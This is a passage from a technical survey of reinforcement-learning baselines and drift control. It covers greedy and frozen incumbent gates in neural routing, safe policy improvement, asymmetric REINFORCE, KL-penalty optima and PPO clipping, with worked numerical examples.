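This test, which we can call the gate, applies to the incumbent and not to the policy in training. The algorithm never copies the incumbent's parameters back into the policy if training goes wrong. The incumbent also doesn't pull the policy towards itself, because as a baseline it leaves the average update unchanged. In *GASE* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), for example, the policy's parameters change at every step, and the test controls only the baseline network. The paper's description of the test is easy to misread on this point, because it lists among its contributions a significance test that determines "whether the model parameters should be updated", which Wang, Bai and colleagues expect to make the results more credible.

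Some of Kool and colleagues' runs failed even with the gate in place. At 20 nodes, they tried networks with five and eight layers instead of three. When the learning rate started ten times higher than usual, three of the four runs with these deeper networks ended with an average route length of 10.43, which is 172% above the optimum. These policies were no better than visiting the points in random order, which also gives an average length of about 10.43 because the route has 20 legs and two random points in a unit square are about 0.521 apart on average. At the usual learning rate, all four runs succeeded.

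Sepúlveda and Ruz (2026) report a more dramatic case in *Baseline-Free Policy Optimization for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*. They trained an attention model on 100-node travelling salesman problems. In the first epoch, with a moving average as part of the baseline, the average route length fell from about 52, the level of random routes, to 9.8. The frozen incumbent then became the baseline, and the average rose back to about 52. This happened with both random seeds, and the policy did not recover in 800 epochs of training. The baseline did not prevent the collapse, but Sepúlveda and Ruz could still report a result of 9.79 because they kept the checkpoint that did best on a validation set.

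They explain the collapse as a feedback loop. A weak incumbent makes the updates noisy, the noise ruins the policy, and the ruined policy makes the incumbent worse. The last step does not fit a gated incumbent, because a policy whose routes average 52 cannot pass a test against a copy whose routes average 9.8. They used the RL4CO software library. *From Comparison to Selection* (Lassoued, Tertia and colleagues, 2026), which also used RL4CO, describes an incumbent that changes only when the new policy beats it on held-out instances.

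If the gate worked as described, the incumbent's high quality may have prevented a recovery. As the previous section showed, the average squared advantage is the variance of the reward plus the squared gap between the baseline and the mean reward. For random routes through 100 points, the variance is only about 4 to 6, while the squared gap between 52 and 9.8 is almost 1,800. An incumbent far better than the policy would have made the squared advantages hundreds of times larger than if the baseline had been the average of a few samples. Almost every sampled route would have been much worse than the baseline, and the differences between routes, which the policy has to learn from, would have been small by comparison.

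It is less clear what started the collapse. Sepúlveda and Ruz call it a structural limitation of the method, but that seems too strong. Kool and colleagues trained on 100 nodes without this problem, using a shallower network and larger batches. The same baseline also worked well in Sepúlveda and Ruz's own vehicle routing experiments with 100 customers. After about 312,000 updates, the model trained with it reached an average length of 16.59, slightly better than GRPO's 16.78.

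### A better average can hide worse routes

Even if engineers used the test to decide which model to deploy, it would guard only against a worse average. If the differences were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, a new policy with the smallest gain that passes, 0.0033, would still produce a longer route on about 49% of instances.

The losses can also be concentrated in one kind of instance. Suppose a new policy shortens nine routes in ten by 0.02 and lengthens the tenth by 0.1, perhaps because its customers are tightly clustered. The mean gain is 0.9 × 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.008, the standard deviation is 0.036, and $t$ is about 22. The policy passes the test easily, although routes for clustered customers are consistently longer. Ruling this out would require separate tests for each group, or an objective based on the worst case relative to the reference.

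### Gates that control data or deployment

AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, used a gate with more influence over training. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the best player so far generated all the training games. After each iteration, the newly trained player faced the best one and replaced it if it won "by a margin of 55%". *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives the threshold as a winning ratio of 55 percent or higher. A player that fell short generated no training games, so a bad update could not lower the quality of the data.

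This gate also requires a larger improvement than a t-test does. In a match of 400 games, for example, an equally strong player would reach 55% about one time in forty, and a player with a true win rate of 52% would reach it only about one time in eight. With enough games, the 52% player would almost always pass the t-test but almost never reach the 55% threshold.

AlphaZero, which succeeded AlphaGo Zero and learned chess and shogi as well as Go, dropped the gate. It kept a single network, updated it continually and generated games with the latest parameters. The gate was evidently not essential for learning these games, but the two programs differed in other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the gate's effect.

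Research on safe policy improvement deals with cases where trying out a bad policy is harmful, as in medicine, and the learner has only records of the incumbent's decisions. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) splits these records into two parts. Its algorithm chooses a candidate policy using the first part and calculates a lower confidence bound on the candidate's expected reward using the second. It returns the candidate only if the bound exceeds a required level, which can be the incumbent's own performance. Otherwise the incumbent stays in use. The probability of returning a policy below the required level is at most a chosen value, such as 5%.

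Such a guarantee can require a lot of data, because the records come from the incumbent and not from the candidate. The algorithm therefore needs the off-policy correction described in the first section, whose probability ratios multiply over a sequence of decisions. Hoeffding's inequality, a simple bound for averages of bounded quantities, can be used to estimate how much data is needed. With rewards between 0 and 1, about 15,000 sequences generated by the candidate would give a 95% lower bound 0.01 below the measured average. If the sequences come from the incumbent instead, each contains 20 decisions, and the candidate can make each decision up to 1.2 times as probable, the weights can reach 1.2²⁰ ≈ 38. The same bound then needs 38² times as many sequences, or roughly 22 million. Thomas and colleagues use tighter bounds. They also offer a version based on the t-test, which needs less data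 but gives only an approximate guarantee. Routing avoids the problem because a computer can generate new instances at will and run both policies on them.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) restricts the new policy where data are scarce, instead of accepting or rejecting it as a whole. "Baseline" means the incumbent, as in conservative bandits. The algorithm counts how often each action occurs in each situation in the records. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy must keep the incumbent's probability for that action. It can redistribute the remaining probability among the actions that meet the threshold.

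In the three-answer example from the first section, suppose 20 recorded outputs contain A 4 times, B 10 times and C 6 times, and the threshold is 5. A's count is below the threshold, so its probability has to stay at 0.2. The algorithm can move the other 0.8 to B, which has a higher reward than C. This raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.68. Always choosing A would earn 1, but four examples are too few for the algorithm to rely on. With a threshold of 11, nothing would change because all three counts would be below it.

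In problems with a finite number of situations, Laroche and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the new policy is worse than the incumbent by at most a certain margin. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the threshold, so halving the margin requires four times as many examples of every action whose probability the algorithm may change. Like the test of Thomas and colleagues, the guarantee concerns expected reward, so some individual cases can still turn out worse.

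### Averaging many routes instead of keeping an incumbent

Later routing methods often do without the incumbent. The same optimal round trip can begin at any of its points, so Kwon, Choo and colleagues (2020), in *POMO*, build one route from every possible starting point and use the average reward as a shared baseline. GRPO later used this group-mean baseline for language models. Without an incumbent, a significance test has no purpose, and *A deep learning Attention model to solve the Vehicle Routing Problem* (2022) explicitly drops the test when adopting the POMO method.

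For comparison, Kwon and colleagues retrained the attention model with a greedy incumbent. When each model built one greedy route per instance, the gap on 100-node travelling salesman problems was 3.51% for the retrained model and 1.07% for POMO. For vehicle routing with 100 customers, the gaps relative to a strong conventional solver were 6.72% and 3.00%. POMO's travelling salesman gap fell to 0.46% when it built a greedy route from every starting point and kept the shortest.

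The two methods also differ in how many routes they sample. At 100 nodes, POMO learns from 100 routes per instance and the older method from one, although parallel processing keeps the time per epoch similar (about seven minutes against six). With fewer routes, POMO's advantage is much smaller. Sepúlveda and Ruz ran POMO with four starting points, and after 800 epochs on 100-customer vehicle routing it averaged 16.51, compared with 16.59 for the frozen incumbent. On 50-node travelling salesman problems, after 100 epochs, POMO averaged 5.90 and the incumbent 5.89. So the incumbent can be competitive when training is stable.

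Both approaches remain in use. Lassoued and colleagues call the rollout baseline standard practice for attention-based routing. *Geometric Self-Supervised Pre-training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) still replaces its incumbent after a paired t-test at the 5% level. So does *Towards Reliable Aerial Ground Vehicle Collaboration* (2026), which presents a planner for drones and ground vehicles. It describes the baseline as "updated conservatively", though the policy that plans the routes changes with every batch. *MixRoute* (2026) uses POMO's shared average, while *EGAM* (2026) averages over several transformed copies of each instance and reports better convergence than with a greedy incumbent.

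Kwon and colleagues prefer the average for two reasons. First, sampled routes seldom beat greedy ones, so a greedy incumbent makes most advantages negative and the updates noisier. Second, they argue that the incumbent and the policy are closely related networks that may perform poorly in the same way, causing training to settle too early on a mediocre solution. Wang and colleagues also warn that relying on a greedy model can lead to local optima, although they keep the incumbent and its test. The incumbent does not change the expected update, so any such effect would have to come from noise in finite batches. POMO's resistance to early convergence may also come partly from its varied starting points, which change the routes the policy samples as well as the baseline.

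## Can a baseline change where training ends up?

A baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled answer leaves the average update unchanged, as the first section showed, but it can still change the policy that training ends at. Each run follows one random path. The baseline affects the noise in each update, and each update changes the policy that produces the next samples.

Suppose the first draw in the three-answer example is B. If the baseline is the mean reward (0.5), B has an advantage of 0.1, so B becomes more probable and A less. If the baseline is the greedy answer's reward (0.6), B's advantage is zero and the policy stays the same. The two runs then draw their next answers with different probabilities, so their policies can move further apart.

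### Equal variance, different outcomes

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas et al., 2020) separated this effect from the effect of variance. The variance of an update is a quadratic function of the baseline, with its minimum at some value $b^*$. The baselines $b^* + \varepsilon$ and $b^* - \varepsilon$ therefore give updates with the same average and variance, so any systematic difference between them must have another cause.

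The test problem was a three-armed bandit, a task in which the learner repeatedly chooses one of three options ("arms") and receives a reward. The arms paid 1, 0.7 and 0. The initial policy chose the worst arm about 88% of the time and the best one only 0.6% of the time. Chung and colleagues used the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update according to how strongly the parameters affect the probabilities. Drawing arm $a$ then changes only that arm's raw score:

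$$\theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a + \alpha\,\frac{r_a - b}{\pi(a)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. They ran the algorithm 15 times with each baseline. With $b^* - 0.5$, the policy quickly settled on one arm, and in some runs it was the arm that paid 0.7. With $b^* + 0.5$, all 15 runs reached the best arm. Some runs with $b^*$ itself, the baseline with the least variance, also ended at the 0.7 arm.

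A baseline can change where training ends up because it affects the sign of the advantage. When the baseline is low, most advantages are positive, so drawing an arm usually makes the policy more likely to draw it again. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. When the baseline is high, most advantages are negative, and the arm just drawn usually loses probability to the others. This non-committal behaviour can slow learning, but it makes the policy less likely to get stuck.

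A policy can get stuck on the worse arm when the baseline is below every reward. Suppose two arms give rewards of 1 and 0 and the baseline is −1, so that even the worse arm has an advantage of +1. If both arms start with a probability of 0.5 and the step size is 0.5, drawing the worse arm raises its probability to 0.73 after one draw, 0.84 after two and 0.91 after three. The chance of drawing the worse arm every time is 0.5 × 0.73 × 0.84 × 0.91 × …, which levels off at about 0.24, so roughly one run in four would never draw the better arm. In Chung and colleagues' simulations with this baseline, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs converged to the worse arm at three increasing step sizes.

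Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 removes the trap in this problem, because drawing either arm then makes the better one more likely. Chung and colleagues prove that with three arms, the minimum-variance baseline can lead to the wrong arm with positive probability, whatever the step size. That baseline can fall below the second-highest reward, here 0.7, and drawing the second-best arm then reinforces that arm. A baseline between the two highest rewards, 0.7 and 1, has higher variance but leads to the best arm with probability 1.

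An engineer usually can't set a baseline between the two highest rewards, because that requires knowing both rewards. The current policy's mean reward is a more practical choice, and none of the 15 runs that used it ended at the wrong arm.

The same pattern appeared in a task with many steps. An agent had to cross a grid of four rooms to reach a goal with a reward of 1, passing through rooms with goals worth 0.6 and 0.3. With a baseline set 1 below the minimum-variance value, the agent settled on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. With higher baselines, the agent earned more reward and its policy stayed more random, but it did not fully converge to the best route.

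These results depend partly on the natural gradient, which divides by the probability of the drawn arm and so makes very large updates when that probability is small. With the ordinary gradient, which REINFORCE and most language-model methods use, Chung and colleagues prove that the policy in the two-arm problem converges to the better arm. In practice, the policy could still stay near the worse arm for a long time when the baseline was negative.

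### How fast a policy commits

Mei and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, use a measure of this behaviour called the committal rate. Imagine that the policy happens to draw the same action $a$ every time. The committal rate is the largest exponent $\kappa$ for which

$$t^{\kappa}\,\big[1 - \pi_t(a)\big]$$

stays bounded as the number of draws $t$ grows. It measures how quickly the probability of every other action disappears.

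The critical value is 1. If the remaining probability, that of drawing any action other than $a$, shrinks like $1/t^2$, the policy may never draw another action again. For example, if the remaining probabilities are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of drawing $a$ every time is exactly one half. If they shrink like $1/t$, as in 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance that the first $t$ draws are all $a$ is $1/(t+1)$, which falls to zero. Every other action is then eventually drawn again.

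Without a baseline, and with positive rewards, the natural policy gradient has an infinite committal rate. Each draw of an action adds at least a fixed amount to that action's raw score, so repeated draws shrink the probability of all other actions exponentially. Subtracting the policy's mean reward lowers the rate to 1. As the policy concentrates on one action, the mean reward approaches that action's reward, so the action's advantage approaches zero and further draws have less and less effect. If the policy then draws a better action, the mean rises above the dominant action's reward, and the dominant action starts to lose probability.

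Mei and colleagues prove that, with this baseline and a suitable step size, the policy converges to the best action with probability 1, and the shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. The updates have unbounded variance with or without the baseline, so reduced variance cannot explain the difference.

The guarantee can take a long time to have an effect in practice. In one simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, the best action had a mean reward of 0.97 and the second-best 0.95. The policy started with a probability of 0.88 on the second-best action and stayed near that action for about eight million updates before finding the best one. The theory also assumes that the baseline is the policy's true mean reward, but a group mean estimates it from only a few samples.

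### What this implies for frozen and greedy baselines

Neither group tested a baseline anchored to a reference policy, but their results suggest what to expect. Suppose training has moved the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so that the mean reward has risen from 0.5 to 0.78. Three possible baselines now give very different advantages:

| Baseline | A | B | C | Samples with a positive advantage |
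|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reference's mean (0.5) | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.5 | 90% |
| Current policy's mean (0.78) | +0.22 | −0.18 | −0.78 | 60% |
| Current greedy answer (1) | 0 | −0.4 | −1 | 0% |

B's raw score falls by 0.054 on average in all three cases. With the frozen baseline, however, each draw of B raises B's score and only draws of the other answers lower it, so a run that happens to draw B several times in a row moves towards B.

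A frozen baseline also lacks the damping that Mei and colleagues describe. If the policy has drifted to a probability of 0.96 for B and 0.02 each for A and C, its mean reward is 0.596. With that mean as the baseline, B's advantage is only 0.004. With the frozen baseline, it stays at 0.1 however probable B becomes. Under the natural gradient, this constant advantage gives an infinite committal rate. Using a frozen reference's score as the baseline therefore seems likely to make training less cautious as the policy improves.

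A greedy baseline usually has the opposite effect. In captioning and routing, most samples scored below the greedy output, at least early in training. Most advantages are then negative, which favours non-committal behaviour. When the greedy output comes from the current policy, its advantage is always zero, so sampling it repeatedly can't reinforce it. If the greedy output is worse than the average sample, the effect reverses. A baseline above the average should make training less likely to settle too early, which was Kwon and colleagues' concern about using a greedy baseline.

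These effects are probably weaker in language models than in bandits. Chung et al. and Mei et al. studied small policies that learned from individual draws, while a language-model batch averages over many answers, so lucky draws have less influence. Non-committal behaviour doesn't preserve variety, as captioning models trained with the greedy baseline still became much more repetitive. This happened because the average update itself moves probability towards outputs with high rewards.

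### Lowering the baseline when the samples are old

So far the samples have come from the policy in training. If they come from an older policy $\mu$ and the algorithm doesn't correct for this with probability ratios, the baseline affects even the average update. Lowering a baseline $V$ by $\delta$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(r - V + \delta)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(r - V)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big] + \delta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\big].$$

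The last term is the gradient of supervised training on the older policy's outputs, whatever their reward. It is zero while the two policies agree, and as they separate it grows and pulls the policy in training back towards the older one. If $\mu$ gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the policy in training has moved to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the term changes the three raw scores by −0.4$\delta$, +0.2$\delta$ and +0.2$\delta$.

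Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) built a method on this in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. Their method uses old samples without probability ratios and sets the baseline slightly below the samples' average reward. Their explanation is that a model has less to learn from another policy's failures, which it may be unlikely to repeat, than from that policy's successes. In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead interpret the lower baseline as ordinary REINFORCE plus a regularisation term, which is the imitation term in the equation above.

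For a softmax policy over a finite set of answers, the average update to the raw score of answer $y$ is proportional to

$$\mu(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big) - \big(V^{\mu} - V\big)\,\pi(y),$$

where $V^\mu$ is the older policy's mean reward. If $V$ is below $V^\mu$, the second term works as a brake, because an answer's score rises more slowly as the answer becomes more probable. Training then settles at a policy that Arnal and colleagues prove is at least as good as $\mu$. If $V$ equals $V^\mu$, the brake disappears. Each score changes by the same amount at every step, and the answer with the largest upward push eventually takes all the probability.

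That answer need not be the best one, because the size of the push also depends on how often the older policy produced it. Suppose $\mu$ gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, so that its mean reward is 0.46. Training on its samples until nothing changes leads to these policies:

| Baseline | A (reward 1) | B (reward 0.6) | C (reward 0) | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 13.7% | 65.8% | 20.5% | 0.53 |
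| 0 | 21.7% | 78.3% | 0% | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 15.6% | 84.4% | 0% | 0.66 |
| 0.46 (the mean) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.60 |

With the mean as the baseline, A disappears, and later rounds of sampling can't bring it back. With a baseline of 0, each round multiplies an answer's probability by its reward and rescales the total to one. If every round draws new samples from the latest policy, A overtakes B in the fourth round. A baseline of −1 is safe but slow, because each round hardly moves the policy from $\mu$.

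Arnal and colleagues observed the same transition in a bandit with 100 arms. The initial policy's average reward was about 0.54. With baselines below that value, the final policy still used several arms, and repeated rounds of training kept improving it. Once the baseline reached 0.54, the policy collapsed to a single, suboptimal arm, and further rounds didn't help.

They then trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on mathematical problems. Each model learned from eight answers per problem, scored +1 if correct and −1 if wrong. They replaced the copy that generated the answers only every 250 training steps. Accuracy tended to rise as the baseline approached the group mean from below. It collapsed when the baseline was at or above the group mean, and sooner with higher baselines. On the larger Llama model, all seven runs that used the group mean as the baseline collapsed,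 while the seven runs with a baseline 0.1 lower were stable.

Shifting the baseline changes the relative weight of correct and wrong answers. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate of 50%, an unshifted group mean gives correct and wrong answers a total weight of 0.25 each. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 gives correct answers 0.30 and wrong ones 0.20. The direction of the shift is easy to get wrong. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), which derives such weights for several algorithms, gives the recommended shift for asymmetric REINFORCE as +0.01, which would raise the baseline, but Arnal and colleagues recommend about −0.1.

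With this method, if all eight answers to a problem are wrong, each still has an advantage of +0.1, so training reinforces all of them. This helps keep the policy near the older one, but it also preserves the older policy's mistakes. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) raises the related objection that guaranteeing stability generally requires lowering the baseline to the lowest possible reward, at which point the algorithm learns nothing from negative examples.

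### Do the gains hold up?

Arnal and colleagues found that asymmetric REINFORCE learned faster than GRPO from old samples and reached a higher accuracy, though they say a firm conclusion would need more tests. A later comparison was much less favourable. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on answers that were 64 to 79 updates old and averaged its accuracy over seven mathematical benchmarks:

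| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.0% |
| Asymmetric REINFORCE | 47.2% |
| SNIB (normalises the probability ratios) | 49.1% |
| VESPO (weights whole answers) | 55.1% |
| MinPRO | 58.3% |

GRPO scored 57.8% when the answers were nearly fresh, so old samples reduced its score by about 11 points. Lowering the baseline recovered almost none of that loss. MinPRO, the method Lei and colleagues propose, multiplies each token's probability ratio by the smallest ratio earlier in the same answer, so it gives little weight to text that follows a passage the current policy would be unlikely to write.

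The comparison measures peak accuracy, because Lei and colleagues saved a checkpoint every ten steps and reported the one with the highest average score. It therefore shows little of the benefit of a method that mainly prevents a late collapse. Even so, the result suggests that a constant shift is a poor substitute for correcting the mismatch between the two policies, at least when answers are long.

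### Why a KL penalty determines the right baseline

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, ask when training on another policy's samples can work. At minimum, they require the optimal policy to be a stationary point, meaning that the average update there is zero. They prove that the updates they consider can meet this requirement in only two ways.

One is the off-policy correction from the first section, applied to whole answers. It becomes impractical for long answers because the ratios for each token are multiplied together. A ratio of only 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens gives a product of about 21,000, so a few answers can dominate the batch.

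The other way requires a KL penalty and one particular baseline. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \beta\log Z \qquad \text{for every } y.$$

At the optimum, every answer therefore has the same reward after the penalty. Cao and colleagues call this value the optimal soft value. In the three-answer example, with the original probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 as the reference and $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal probabilities are about 0.43, 0.48 and 0.09. A's reward of 1 loses 0.38 to the penalty, B's 0.6 gains 0.02, and C's 0 gains 0.62, so all three end up at 0.62.

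If the baseline is also 0.62, every advantage is zero, and it no longer matters which policy produced the samples. With any other baseline, every answer has the same non-zero advantage. The average update then pushes the policy towards the older policy if the baseline is too low, or away from it if the baseline is too high. The group mean of the *penalised* rewards is automatically 0.62, because every penalised reward is 0.62.

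Without a KL penalty, different answers still have different rewards at the optimum, so no single baseline can make all the advantages zero. This is consistent with the collapses that Arnal and colleagues observed with the group mean as the baseline, since they used neither a KL penalty nor probability ratios. Many recent recipes also omit the penalty, so they have to rely on fresh samples or probability ratios instead.

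### How a lower baseline implements pessimism

An algorithm that learns only from recorded answers can overestimate answers that are rare in the records. The standard remedy is pessimism, which judges a policy by the worst case consistent with the data. Cao and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, lowering the baseline by a constant in the KL-penalised method has the same effect. The shifted update solves a game between two players. One chooses a policy, and the other chooses the reward function that makes this policy look worst compared with the older policy, subject to a penalty for fitting the recorded rewards badly. Moving probability to answers that the records hardly cover is risky in this game, because the second player can assign them low rewards with little penalty.

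The shift also reduces how much the data must cover. The guarantee for the unshifted group mean requires data that cover every policy the algorithm might choose, while with the shift, the result is nearly as good as that of any single policy the data cover well. The older policy covers itself perfectly, so with enough data the new policy should be at most slightly worse than the older one. This is close to the strictest of the three meanings of conservatism, a minimum level of performance, but it applies to the reward after the KL penalty, not the reward itself.

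In the proof, the shift shrinks as the data grow:

$$\delta = \frac{m-1}{2m\sqrt{n}}$$

for $n$ prompts with $m$ answers each. With 10,000 prompts and eight answers per prompt, $\delta$ is about 0.004. That is much smaller than the 0.1 that worked for Arnal and colleagues, although their version has no KL penalty and is not covered by the guarantee. The proof also concerns the exact minimum of the training objective, which real training may not reach. Finally, it assumes that the same choices always lead to the same situation. That is true when a model writes text alone, but not when it works with people or software that may respond unpredictably.

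### Hasty with fresh samples, cautious with old ones

Lowering the baseline always makes the algorithm imitate its samples more, whether they are good or bad. With fresh samples, the policy imitates its own recent draws. The effect is zero on average, but a few unlucky draws make similar draws more likely, and nothing outside the policy corrects the error. With old samples, the policy imitates a distribution that stays fixed while the policy changes, so lowering the baseline pulls the policy back toward that distribution. How far this limits total drift depends on how often the older policy is replaced. In Arnal and colleagues' experiments, a newer copy replaced it every 250 steps, so the pull limited drift within each round but not over the whole run.

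By the same reasoning, the expected effects of the two anchored baselines reverse when an algorithm reuses old samples without probability ratios. As the policy improved, a frozen reference's score would lie further below the average and pull the policy more strongly towards whichever policy produced the samples. A greedy baseline would usually lie above the average, where Arnal and colleagues' models collapsed. The self-critical captioning method and ReMax avoid this problem by drawing new samples from the current policy, but an engineer who kept the greedy baseline and reused old answers to save computation could run into it.

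## How far do a KL penalty and clipping let a policy drift?

A baseline limits drift only as a side effect, and only when training reuses old samples. Engineers use a KL penalty, clipping or both to limit drift deliberately, but neither sets a maximum distance from the reference policy.

### Where the KL penalty stops the policy

For one prompt, the penalised objective is

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

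Writing $r(y)$ as $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$ brings both sums under one logarithm:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}} = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),$$

where $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$ and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The term $\beta\log Z$ does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies agree, so $\pi^*$ is the only maximum. This is the formula that the previous section used.

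At the optimum, each answer has its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. For the three answers with rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, the optimum depends on $\beta$ as follows:

| $\beta$ | A | B | C | Mean reward | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
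| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 1.39 |
| 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.61 |

A policy that always chose A would have a drift of log 5 ≈ 1.61, so with $\beta$ = 0.04 the penalty barely affects the result. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) gives 0.04 as GRPO's default and notes that, at every $\beta$, the optimum favours whatever raises the reward. A larger $\beta$ shrinks both useful and unwanted changes.

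The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes $\beta$ as the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. The policy keeps drifting as long as the extra reward exceeds the extra penalty. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compares RL training of an image generator with picking the best of several images from the original model. It calculates that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no output can become more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as probable as it was under the reference. This factor is 2.7 for a $\beta$ of 1, about 22,000 for 0.1 and about 72 billion for 0.04.

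With rewards of only 0 or 1, a success rate of $q$ under the reference becomes

$$p = \frac{e^{1/\beta}q}{1-q+e^{1/\beta}q}$$

at the optimum. A success rate of 0.1% rises to about 0.27% if $\beta$ is 1 and to about 96% if it is 0.1. With $\beta$ at 0.04, a model that succeeded once in a million attempts would end up succeeding almost always. Real runs don't get that far, because a model that almost never samples the right answer has almost nothing to reinforce. When the penalty is this weak, the number and size of the updates limit drift more than the penalty does.

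The KL penalty guarantees a limit on drift, but the limit is loose. Exact gradient ascent that starts at the reference never lowers the penalised objective, so $\beta$ times the drift cannot exceed the reward gained so far. With rewards between 0 and 1, drift is at most $1/\beta$, or 25 for a $\beta$ of 0.04. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a bound of this kind and notes that it limits the size of the policy change but not its direction.

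A policy can collapse completely despite a KL penalty. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) studies models that lose reward for wrong answers and can decline to answer. If the reference declines 10% of the time on every question, a policy that always declines has a KL divergence from the reference of only log 10 ≈ 2.3. If always declining raises the average reward by 0.2, the collapsed policy scores higher than the reference on the penalised objective whenever $\beta$ is below 0.2/2.3 ≈ 0.087.

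### What clipping does in each case

PPO's clipped objective uses the ratio $\rho = \pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y)$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch. For a sample with advantage $A$, the objective is

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the sample affects its own probability like this:

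| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Raises it | Raises it | No effect |
| Negative | No effect | Lowers it | Lowers it |

The gradient disappears only when the probability has moved far enough in the direction the advantage favours. If a good answer has become less probable, or a bad one more probable, the minimum is the unclipped term, so the gradient still pushes the probability back. For a bad answer, this correction grows with the ratio and has no upper limit, so some recipes add a second clip, called dual clipping, for this case. *Mind the Domain Gap* (2026), for example, sets the dual-clip parameter to 3.

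Removing a sample's gradient does not keep its ratio inside the range. At the first gradient step on a new batch, the current and old policies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Clipping therefore never affects training that takes only one gradient step per batch. If the first step is large, it can move ratios far outside the range. In the three-answer example, the average update changes the raw scores of A, B and C by 0.10, 0.05 and −0.15 times the step size. With a step size of 10, A's probability goes from 0.20 to 0.38 in one step, a ratio of 1.9.

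Other samples can also push a ratio out of the range. When A's ratio passes 1.2, draws of A lose their gradient, but draws of C still lower C's probability, and some of that probability goes to A. In a neural network, all outputs share parameters, so an update on any sample can change the ratio of any other. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that clipping does not bound the KL divergence.

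RL fine-tuning of language models usually applies the clipping range to each token separately, so the probability of a whole answer can change much more than that of any one token. If an update makes each of 100 tokens 2% more probable, every ratio stays well inside the range, but the whole answer becomes 1.02¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7.2 times as probable.

The clipping range also moves, because each new batch centres it on the latest policy's probabilities, so small changes compound. Ten rises of 20% multiply a probability by 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2. Over hundreds of batches, a rare token could become near-certain without leaving the range in any one batch. Changes would not compound in this way if the range were centred on a frozen reference.

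### Replacing the clip with a quadratic penalty

Çağatan and colleagues remove the clip and subtract a cost that grows with the square of the change:

$$\rho A - \frac{|A|}{2\varepsilon}(\rho-1)^2.$$

With an advantage of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the slope of this objective is 1 at a ratio of 1, 0.5 at 1.1, zero at 1.2 and −0.5 at 1.3. The clipped objective has a slope of 1 up to 1.2 and zero beyond it. The quadratic version therefore slows the policy before it reaches the edge of the range and pulls it back if it goes past. It still measures change from the previous policy, so small changes still compound.

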